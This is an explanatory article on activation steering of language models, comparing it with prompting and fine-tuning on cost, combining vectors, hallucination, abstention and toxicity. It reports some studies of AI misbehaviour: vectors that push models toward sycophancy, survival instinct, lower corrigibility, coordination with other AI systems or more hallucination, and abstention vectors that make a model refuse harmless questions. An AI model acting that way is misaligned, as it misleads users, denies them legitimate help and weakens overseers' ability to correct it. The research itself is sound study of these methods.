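These estimates leave out the initial processing of the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* counts both stages for a 20-token question preceded by a 100-token steering prompt. The steering prompt accounts for 84% of the initial processing but only 0.41% of the computation for each generated token. Its share of the total computation is therefore substantial when a service answers short questions with one word, but negligible when it writes essays.

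Prompt caching saves a prompt's keys and values so that later requests don't have to recompute them. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested it on four commercial models that carried out web research under a 10,000-token system prompt. With the best caching strategy for each model, the bill fell by 41–80% and the wait for the first token by 6–31%. Providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, which ranges from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so a 100-token instruction to be polite could be cached only as part of a longer system prompt.

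### What steering does not save

Steering still requires producing contrasting examples. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhyme, in a Qwen model and a Llama model. For each trait, they generated 5,000 responses with the model they meant to steer, then used a second model to discard those that did not clearly show or avoid the trait. This needs no human labelling, but it takes far more computation than writing a prompt.

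The developers must then search for a layer and a strength. Subbiah and colleagues tried five strengths at each of two layers, then finer steps around the best one, and repeated this for every trait and both models. The results don't carry over easily from one model to another. Even after they rescaled the vectors to equal length, they needed a strength of 58 at layer 20 in Qwen and only 8 at the same layer in Llama. Good settings for fine-tuning may now be easier to find. O'Neill and colleagues found that one learning rate (the size of each training step) was close to the best for LoRA in both model families they tested, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

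Steering also requires access to the model's activations. A customer using a commercial model through an ordinary API can change the prompt and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, but usually cannot add a vector. A company that runs its own large model may have it spread over several GPUs that each hold only part of an activation, which makes steering harder. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, had to write special code to steer models of up to 70 billion parameters spread this way.

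Finally, every new version needs testing, both for the intended change and for side effects. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), training 23 LoRA runs took about 462 GPU-hours, and evaluating them at intermediate stages took another 195, about 44 minutes per evaluation. A steering vector that takes 15 minutes to prepare could easily take longer to test, and each change in its strength needs a new test.

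### A comparison by criteria

Ostermann and colleagues rate methods on eight criteria, including several that can't easily be priced. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they regularly report a problem, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or limited. The steering column below covers vectors built from differences between activations.

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
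|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity (few unrelated changes) | 0 | − | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

Steering is reversible, but so are prompting and adapters, since developers can delete a prompt or detach an adapter. Ostermann and colleagues give full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility because it permanently changes the weights, but a company that has kept the original 14 GB file can load it again. Their ratings summarise earlier papers rather than a new experiment, and they call them "indicative rather than definitive". Their plus for LoRA's composability is especially doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they describe combining several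 LoRA adapters cleanly as a challenge.

### Can several vectors work together?

If each request needs only one vector, the server can switch between vectors without combining them. But a client may want a chatbot that is polite, concise and cautious in the same reply. The developer can list all three instructions in a prompt, while the obvious approach with steering is to add one vector for each trait.

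Subbiah and colleagues tested several ways of combining vectors, including adding each one at a different layer, removing the overlap between them before adding them, and averaging them. With two vectors, every method weakened the traits, by 15.7 to 40.1 points on a 100-point scale compared with using each vector alone. The method with the smallest loss scored 56 for coherence, below the 75 they required when tuning single vectors. The most coherent method scored 97 but had the largest loss, 40.1 points. When they used four vectors to steer the writing of emails and summaries, most methods produced no sign of the requested traits.

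Some of this loss may be avoidable. In one method, Subbiah and colleagues averaged vectors of equal length and kept the overall strength fixed. If four vectors are perpendicular, their average steers along each one with only a quarter of the original strength. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that the strength needs to rise with the number of traits, which would add another round of tuning. They tested only writing styles, in two fairly small models.

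*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why simply adding the vectors for different traits fails. The vectors can differ in length, by up to 2.8 times at one layer of a small Llama model, so the longest dominates the sum. They can also point in partly opposite directions. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so each cancelled some of the other.

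Their own method finds the space that the traits' directions span and rotates the activation within it towards a combined target, instead of adding the vectors directly. It gives more weight to traits that the current token lacks. They measured success by the geometric mean of the changes in the traits' scores, each on a 10-point scale, and counted the result as negative unless every trait improved. In the small Llama model, simple addition scored 2.30 with one personality trait, 0.49 with two and 0.11 with three. The rotation scored higher each time, at 4.36, 2.32 and 0.99, but it still lost most of its effect by the third trait.

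How well steering vectors combine also depends on the traits. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues successfully combined vectors for output language and conciseness by adding each at its own best layer (*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, 2026). Subbiah and colleagues also tried separate layers, but when they combined two writing styles, the replies often became incoherent.

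## Does steering reduce hallucination?

A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or unsupported, such as a refund policy that a company's chatbot invents. Steering can reduce hallucinations, but only by getting a model to use information it already has or to indicate when it lacks the answer. Steering can also raise a truthfulness score just by making the model answer less often.

### Missing facts and unused facts

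*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and separates factual errors from unfaithfulness to a supplied text. Suppose a chatbot's prompt includes last year's price list, which gives the delivery charge as £5, but the charge has since risen to £7. Answering "£5" would be faithful to the list but false, and the correct answer, "£7", would have no support in it. An edit that makes the model follow its prompt more closely makes "£5" more likely, which improves faithfulness but reduces accuracy.

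Errors of fact also have different causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and still say something else. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of unused knowledge in LLaMA 7B. Probes that read the model's activations told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. The comparison favors the probes, because they only had to label a given answer and would have been right half the time by guessing, while the model had to produce the answer itself.

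An ordinary steering vector is the same for every question. It can make a model more likely to output an answer it already encodes as true, or to output "I don't know". But it can't supply the name of a mayor elected last week, let alone the answers to thousands of future questions. Developers could train a vector to produce that name, but it would push the model towards the same name on other questions too.

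Retrieval searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the results into the prompt, so it can supply the missing fact. Huang reports that one such method, FreshPrompt, raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on 500 questions, including some about changing facts and some with false premises. Adding more evidence helped less and less. Going from one item in the prompt to five added 9.2 points, and going from ten to fifteen added 2.0. No steering result in this section shows as large a gain in correct answers, but Huang warns that such figures can't rank the methods, because the studies used different models, questions and scores.

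Retrieval can also fail, because the search may return an outdated page or the model may ignore a good one. Steering might help with the second problem, since researchers have found directions that shift a model between answering from memory and answering from a supplied passage. But Huang points out that such a direction does not determine which source is right.

### Inference-Time Intervention

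Li and colleagues made an early attempt to steer a model towards truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. For each attention head in LLaMA 7B, they recorded the head's output at the end of every pair and trained a linear probe to predict the label. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was 83.3% accurate.

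They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them. For each one, they found the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true answers, and the standard deviation σ of its outputs along that direction. While the model wrote its reply, they changed each selected head's output a at every token:

a′ = a + ασθ

The strength α is measured in standard deviations (σ), so a head whose output varies little receives a small push. The total push at each layer is constant, so developers can also store it in the model's weights as a fixed offset.

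Steering raised the main score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering along a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. The larger gain came with a rise in cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 2.16 to 2.41. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, therefore rose 28%, from about 8.7 to 11.1.

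When each method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, a prompt with worked examples scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5%. Combining them raised the score to 51.4%, so steering still helped. Some of its effect also carried over to other datasets. The steered model ranked the true answer above a plausible false one on 51.3% of questions from Natural Questions, up from 46.6%, and on 91.1% from TriviaQA, up from 89.6%.

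### Scoring higher by saying less

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model that always gives this answer gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark's main score therefore also includes informativeness. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they increased the steering strength.

In their results for Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Non-answers therefore explain at most about half of the 33-point gain in truthfulness. In LLaMA 7B, a variant that steered individual numbers scored higher on truthfulness than steering whole heads, at 55.3% against 45.1%, but its combined score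 was lower, at 39.2%, and its cross-entropy was 4.01.

A method can also make answers more informative but less often truthful. Huang describes results for DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers before choosing each token. In a larger LLaMA model, DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 56.4%. But the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, because the model gave far fewer empty replies.

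Huang therefore recommends separating three quantities. Coverage, C, is the share of questions that the model answers. The selective error, R_sel, is the share of those answers that are wrong, and the joint error is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer:

R_joint = C × R_sel

Suppose a chatbot answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. After steering, it declines 40 and gets 20 of the other 60 wrong. Its joint error, measured over all questions, falls from 30% to 20%, but its selective error, measured over only the questions it answers, rises from 30% to 33%. Customers receive fewer false answers, but each answer they receive is slightly more likely to be false.

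### How far can a model be pushed?

Raj measured how strongly vectors can steer a model before it gets worse at other things. The study covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llama, one Mistral and one Qwen) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

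For each behaviour and model, Raj built a difference-of-means vector and chose the layer where it changed multiple-choice answers most. Raj then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on any of three tests of knowledge and common sense. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the pessimistic end of the loss's 95% confidence interval instead of the measured loss. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) gave 56 cases for each limit. In some cases no useful strength stayed within the limit, so Raj left the model unsteered.

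Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still moved the behaviour in the right direction and stayed within its budget.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Survived on new questions | Survivors as a share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) | 77% |

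Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 passed the accuracy tests. Raj notes that chance may explain some of the failures. Each test had at most 1,500 questions, so the pessimistic estimate could cross the limit without any real loss of accuracy.

Steering could pass those three tests and still weaken other abilities. Under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. Raj used only 64 mathematics problems, and the fall in accuracy was clearly larger than chance in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is stronger evidence than any single result.

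Raj built the hallucination vectors from questions with two answers, only one of which invents something or accepts a false premise, and applied them without further tuning to 150 two-answer TruthfulQA questions. The probabilities moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, but four of the eight were attempts to make the model hallucinate more. Three of the four attempts to reduce hallucination worked, raising the probability of the truthful answer by 4.2 to 9.2 percentage points. In the fourth, on Qwen2.5, the vector lowered that probability by 1.8 points, which could be chance.

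This success did not carry over to free text. On 24 prompts per model, the AI judge's average hallucination score was 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The vectors meant to reduce hallucination therefore slightly increased it. This may be because a two-answer question supplies the true answer and the model only has to prefer it, whereas in free text the model has to produce the answer itself.

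Individual replies could still look impressive. When asked which Western countries have shorter paid holidays than the US, Llama 3.1 challenged the premise if steered away from hallucination, but named the UK, Australia and New Zealand if steered towards it. Raj picked this example for its contrast, and given the averages, such examples are weak evidence that steering reduces hallucination.

The judge scored replies without information about which model or setting had produced them, but Raj did not check the scores against human ratings. Five of the 12 sets of answers that Raj discarded came from this test, because Llama 3.1 never finished its replies when steered towards hallucination. With so few prompts, a difference of 0.22 is weak evidence that steering makes hallucination worse, but the experiment provides no evidence that it helps. *SteeringSafety* also reports uneven results for hallucination.

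### Steering towards "I don't know"

When a model lacks a fact and can't search for it, its best response is "I don't know." In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that mark whether a model recognises a name. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, but steering the chat model along these directions also changed whether it declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

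*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) describes a procedure used by Ferrando and colleagues and tests its interpretation. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They picked out the features that best separated the two groups. Adding the direction for unknown names made the chat model decline almost every question about such names. Adding the direction for known names made it invent facts about a player who did not exist.

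These pushes were roughly twice as long as the activation they changed. A push that large can alter a behaviour even if the model does not normally rely on the feature. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-name feature to values it takes on real questions, for example by copying its value from a question about an unknown film into a matched question about a known one. This barely changed how often the model declined to answer, and only values beyond the normal range had a strong effect. The same kind of test detected an effect for a refusal direction, so the method alone does not explain the weak result.

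Che and Li also tested difference-of-means directions for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name the value of an unknown one strongly increased "don't know" replies, but the reverse edit did little to reduce them. In Gemma, the reverse edit had the stronger effect. So a developer who finds a vector that makes a model reply "don't know" can't assume that subtracting it will make the model answer.

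The vector also affects questions the model could have answered, which is a more practical problem. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for three reasons not to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They made each pair of examples from one template. A pair might be "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" and "Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?", where the second novel is invented. Vectors from these pairs had more effect than vectors from unrelated sets of questions, presumably because the paired questions differed in little besides whether the model should answer them.

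In Qwen3 4B, adding the vectors at some middle layers made the model decline more of the ambiguous and unknowable questions, but also more of the answerable ones. It already refused every harmful request in the test without the vectors. Each vector targeted one reason for abstaining (ambiguity, unknowability or harm) but also affected abstention for the other two. A vector meant to stop a chatbot from inventing facts might therefore also make it refuse harmless requests.

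### Training the effect into the weights

One remedy is to push in opposite directions depending on whether the model knows the answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained a model to do this without any steering at run time. They first sampled ten answers to each training question. If at least seven were right, they labelled the question known, and if at least seven were wrong, unknown. They then recorded activations at the last token of each question and computed the average for each group, μ_known and μ_unknown. Each question received a target activation t:

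t = h + α(μ_unknown − μ_known) for unknown questions

t = h + α(μ_known − μ_unknown) for known questions

In Llama 3.1 8B, they used layer 16 and a strength of 4. They trained one part of that layer to minimize the squared distance between its output and the targets, then put the new weights back into the model. The labels are available only during training, so the new weights have to respond to whatever already distinguishes the two kinds of question in the activations.

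Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three LoRA-based methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table gives results on held-out parts of two datasets. Hallucination here means attempting to answer an unknown question.

| Method | TriviaQA: hallucination | TriviaQA: accuracy on known questions | PopQA: hallucination | PopQA: accuracy on known questions |
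|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 84.3% |

CASAL had the lowest hallucination rates, but the differences between the four methods were small compared with the reduction each achieved. All four also lost some correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions the model can't answer. In the web portion of TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B could answer nearly three questions for every one it couldn't. At that ratio, CASAL would prevent about five attempts at questions the model can't answer per 100 questions asked, and lose about four correct answers. PopQA asks about more obscure subjects, and only about a quarter of the questions clearly classed as known or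 unknown were known. At that ratio, CASAL would prevent about 37 such attempts per 100 questions and lose about two correct answers.

The hallucination rate misses some false claims because Yang and colleagues counted any reply containing a phrase such as "do not have information" as free of hallucination. One of their sample replies passes because it opens with a disclaimer of any knowledge of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, even though it then offers a possible match who supposedly lived from 1868 to 1926. The real duke lived from 1814 to 1896.

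CASAL's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computation to train. With 640 examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. Yang and colleagues also calculate that it needs over 30 times less computation per token than LoRA, because it trains one matrix, at about 0.35 billion operations per token, while LoRA has to run the text through all 32 layers, at about 12 billion. The calculation covers only the final stage of training, so it leaves out sampling ten answers per question, which the LoRA methods also needed, and running the model to record its activations. CASAL also takes more storage, since its new matrix has about 59 million numbers, while rank-8 LoRA corrections to all the model's main matrices have about 21 million.

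Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition, which reduced hallucination by a similar amount. With contrastive activation addition, accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, though few developers would steer so late in a 32-layer model. At the middle layers, where both methods reduced hallucination most, CASAL kept accuracy on known questions at roughly 70–80% or higher. Its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and science stayed within half a point of the original model's.

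These results concern short factual questions, and Yang and colleagues leave long replies and reasoning models to future work. CASAL also reduced hallucination from 72.4% to 33.3% in a model that answers questions about pictures of food, but the model then refused 25.4% of the questions it could answer, up from 13.9%.

Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance without intervening on its activations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an adjustable reward for answering "I don't know". Changing that reward shifts the balance between accuracy and hallucination, much as changing steering strength does. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

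## Does steering reduce toxic language?

Steering reduces toxic language, such as insults, threats, slurs and hate speech, in many small open models, sometimes several-fold. This is easier than reducing hallucination because the model only has to avoid certain text, without supplying a fact it lacks. But the size of the reduction depends on who or what judges the text to be toxic. Few researchers have compared steering with prompting or fine-tuning on this task.

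### How researchers measure toxicity

Most studies give a model an opening that tends to draw a toxic continuation, often from RealToxicityPrompts or from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), whose prompts are designed to provoke toxic replies. A model can continue the same opening in many ways, so some researchers sample several continuations. *GAPS* sampled ten for each of 500 toxic prompts. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, then labelled each of the 5,000 continuations toxic or non-toxic. The toxicity rate is the share labelled toxic.

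Steering can lower a model's toxicity score, but a low score doesn't show that the model still writes well, because gibberish also scores low. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered 18 attention heads in Mistral 7B and cut its average toxicity score from 0.310 to 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. But perplexity rose from 9.4 to 71.8, and an AI judge's fluency rating fell from 1.83 to 0.30 out of 2.

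Researchers therefore usually report the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Neither measures the quality of the continuations. Some researchers also have a second model compute the continuations' perplexity, but this can mislead. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between that perplexity and an AI judge's fluency ratings. A continuation that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, because repetition is easy to predict, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3. The proportion of different words in a text was a much better guide to fluency, with a correlation of 0.81.

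Toxicity classifiers make mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that they can miss subtle toxicity that depends on context, such as a politely worded claim that some group doesn't belong in a country. A classifier that reacts to offensive words can also wrongly flag a sentence that quotes an insult to report it. Wang and colleagues add that earlier attempts to train toxicity out of models sometimes suppressed harmless language, particularly that of minorities.

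AI judges often find more toxicity than the RoBERTa classifier. In Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), *Steering by Influence*, an AI judge flagged 12.3% of an unsteered Llama model's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, while the classifier flagged 3.6%. On TET, the judge flagged 22.4% and the classifier 23.2%. Human ratings give some reason to trust AI judges. When Macocco and colleagues rated 200 continuations from 0 to 2, their AI judge gave the same score on 172 and was within one point on the other 28. But they used a different judge, so their result doesn't establish which count was right for the Llama model.

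### From single neurons to eightfold reductions

*Whispering Experts* (2024) describes AurA, an early method that finds and dampens individual neurons that respond differently to toxic and non-toxic text. AurA reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, and by a factor of up to 3.3 in Falcon 7B on non-toxic prompts. Turner and colleagues' activation addition method is older.

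Newer methods draw on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving its values as little as possible. Suppose one number in the activation ranges from 2 to 6 on toxic text and from 1 to 3 on non-toxic text. Subtracting 2 from the toxic values matches the non-toxic average but gives a range of 0 to 4, while halving them matches both the average and the range. Linear AcT learns a scale and a shift for each number in the activation. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the scales and shifts at all the steered layers together, so that each edit is fitted with the others in place.

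In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) took a different approach, based on control engineering. A push at one layer may leave part of the gap between toxic and non-toxic activations at the next. Their method, PID steering, sets the push at each layer from three quantities: the remaining gap, the total of the gaps at earlier layers, and the change in the gap since the previous layer. The total corrects a gap that persists, and the change keeps the correction from overshooting.

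They compared it with older methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where "layer by layer" means that they computed each layer's edit with the earlier layers already steered:

| Method | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by AI judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Activation addition | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 53.0% |
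| AurA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20% | 5.35% | 14.60 | 51.7% |
| Linear AcT, layer by layer | 1.00% | 4.13% | 14.98 | 51.5% |
| Difference of means, layer by layer | 0.68% | 3.23% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| PID steering | 0.51% | 2.90% | 15.22 | 51.3% |

In Gemma, activation addition had almost no effect, while PID steering cut the share of outputs that a classifier labeled toxic by a factor of 8.2. In Llama 3 8B, PID steering cut that share by a factor of 8.1, from 5.80% to 0.72%. The share that an AI judge labeled toxic fell less, by factors of 4.6 in Gemma and 3.4 in Llama. PID steering also raised Wikipedia perplexity by 9% in Gemma and 6% in Llama, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively.

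Most of this gain did not depend on the control theory. In Gemma, a simple difference of means, computed layer by layer, came within 0.17 points of PID steering on the classifier's toxicity measure, and results varied by about 0.2 points between runs. The table also doesn't compare the methods at equal toxicity, so a weaker PID setting might have had smaller side effects.

Other recent methods show similar trade-offs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that toxicity in Llama 3.2 1B fell from 8.42% to 0.06% on prompts from the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments, while perplexity rose 18%. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) groups activations into clusters and learns how to move them between clusters, because different kinds of toxic language, such as threats and sexist jokes, may need different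 corrections. Its toxicity rates were up to 43% lower than Linear AcT's.

### Steering only where toxicity appears

A constant push disturbs harmless tokens as well as toxic ones. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text are toxic. A constant push of strength 1 causes 1,000 units of disturbance in total. A gate that applies 90% of the push to the toxic tokens and 5% to the others causes 18 + 49 = 67 units. Developers can therefore push harder on the toxic tokens and still disturb the model less overall.

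*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a gate, called DSAS. At each layer, a linear probe estimates how likely it is that a token's activation came from toxic text, and DSAS scales the push by that probability. The probe needs only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for training. Because DSAS changes only when to steer, it works with several existing steering methods.

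One demonstration of the effect avoided offensive text by steering a model away from bananas. One prompt, unrelated to fruit, began a story about an old man in a forest. Under constant contrastive activation addition, the model continued with a passage about programming. With the gate, it wrote that the old man had many children and loved them, even though the overall steering strength was twice as high.

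For toxicity, they tested each method on TET at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. Each cell below gives the toxicity rate with constant steering, then with the gate:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
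| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

The gate helped in all nine cases. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the steering strength, gated steering also had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than constant steering at any given level of toxicity. CAST, which turns steering on or off instead of adjusting its strength gradually, did well in the largest model (11.1%) but poorly in Gemma (14.1%).

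DSAS still changes every number in a token's activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* explains that this can be wasteful because each number multiplies a different column of the next weight matrix and so promotes different words. On yes-or-no questions, steering one well-chosen number in an attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 71.6% and 73.7% for two methods that steered the whole head.

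*GAPS* applies this idea to toxicity with two further gates. One permanently excludes numbers whose values do not reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. The other checks each number's current value at every token and skips those that already look non-toxic, because pushing them would not make the text less toxic but might take the activation outside its normal range.

Under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, DSAS alone reduced the toxic share of Gemma 3 4B's 5,000 continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the two gates reduced it to 0.48%. Perplexity was 16.06 without steering, 15.76 with DSAS alone and 16.54 with the gates added. The average probability of the correct MMLU answer was 0.586, 0.573 and 0.569 respectively. Adding the gates helped less in Qwen3 1.7B, where toxicity fell from 4.06% with DSAS alone to 2.32%.

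The experimenters chose the first gate's threshold on the same Gemma test that produced the 0.48%, which could make the result look better than it is. But the other thresholds they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the choice explains little of the improvement. At matched toxicity, adding the gates left perplexity equal or lower in both models. It also preserved more of Gemma's MMLU performance, but made little difference to Qwen's over most of the range.

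These checks favour gated methods because Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions contain little toxicity, and a method whose gate stays nearly closed on harmless text will pass almost automatically. The checks measure how well the gate protects unrelated tasks, but not how well the model writes when the gate opens.

### Choosing better heads and examples

In CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues keep the constant push but change which attention heads receive it. The probes in Inference-Time Intervention can select heads that predict toxicity without causing it. CausalDetox instead estimates how far each head's output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. This estimate depends on a statistical model of what the heads have in common, such as the topic of the text, so it is weaker evidence of causation than switching a head off would be.

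CausalDetox tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, including one of implied hate speech. It lowered the average toxicity score by between 10% and 49%, and always by more than Inference-Time Intervention did. The reported advantage of "up to 5.34%" is a difference of 0.0534 on the scale from 0 to 1. Fluency held up fairly well. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, perplexity was 13.0 both without steering and with CausalDetox, but 19.4 with Inference-Time Intervention. The main experiments did not test general knowledge or compare fluency at equal toxicity.

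Two people also rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with Inference-Time Intervention and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The drop with CausalDetox amounts to about three fewer toxic outputs in every 60, so it supports the automatic scores only weakly.

Dixon and colleagues instead gave more weight to example sentences that strongly influence how the model represents toxicity, then applied LinEAS as before. In Gemma 2 2B, an AI judge flagged 34.4% of continuations as toxic without steering, 9.5% with ordinary LinEAS and 1.8% with the weighted version. Both versions lowered MMLU accuracy from 55% to 52%. The weighted version raised Wikipedia perplexity from 32.3 to 34.6, while the ordinary one barely changed it.

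This nineteen-fold reduction was measured on Jigsaw, which also supplied the training examples. On RealToxicityPrompts and TET, the same edit reduced toxicity only about threefold. The weighting also failed badly when Dixon and colleagues combined it with another method, Linear AcT, in Llama 3.2 3B. MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the judge still flagged 17.7% of continuations.

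### Would a prompt or fine-tuning have worked as well?

*GAPS* includes no prompted or fine-tuned baseline. The main experiments on PID steering, DSAS and weighted examples also lack one, and compare steering only with other steering methods. They show which steering method works best, but not whether a developer should choose steering over prompting or fine-tuning.

*LinEAS* compares steering with prompting. Gemma 2 2B, when instructed to avoid toxicity, produced toxic continuations for 4.60% of RealToxicityPrompts and 12.32% of TET. Linear AcT, using only 32 sentences, reduced these rates to 1.60% and 7.76%. In a later version of the experiment, in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the LinEAS method reached 0.73% and 4.02%. Its perplexity was 15.46, compared with 14.81 for the prompt, and its MMLU accuracy was one point lower.

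Both versions also include a baseline trained by reinforcement learning. This baseline reduced toxicity more than steering did, often with similar perplexity and MMLU accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* says it had "strong oracle supervision", which presumably means direct feedback on how toxic its output was. It took 5,940 seconds to train, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 16 for Linear AcT.

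Macocco and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested ten detoxifying prompts, LoRA and three steering methods on TET. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than either prompting or LoRA, often by a wide margin. The order reversed when the task was to make models write about a given topic.

However, their LoRA baseline was small, with rank 2 and 455 training examples, and they had chosen its settings on the topic-writing task. They acknowledge that automatically optimised prompts might do better than their simple ones. Several of them also helped develop Linear AcT, one of the winning methods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steering can beat a simple instruction or a small LoRA run, but not that it beats well-resourced training.

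Wang and colleagues compared steering with their own fine-tuning method, which trains the selected attention heads to concentrate the information about toxicity. The better method depended on the number of heads. With 18 heads in Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning lowered the toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.220, and steering lowered it to 0.238. With 36 heads, fine-tuning lowered it to 0.231 and steering to 0.183. Doing both lowered it to 0.169. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score by at most 12%, which is mild suppression rather than the permanent unlearning they describe. Their main experiments don't include ordinary LoRA or a detoxifying prompt.

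Steering and prompting can also work together. *Whispering Experts* tested AurA with and without instructions placed before the prompt. AurA reduced toxicity in every case, by an average factor of 2.35.

### Small models and chat models

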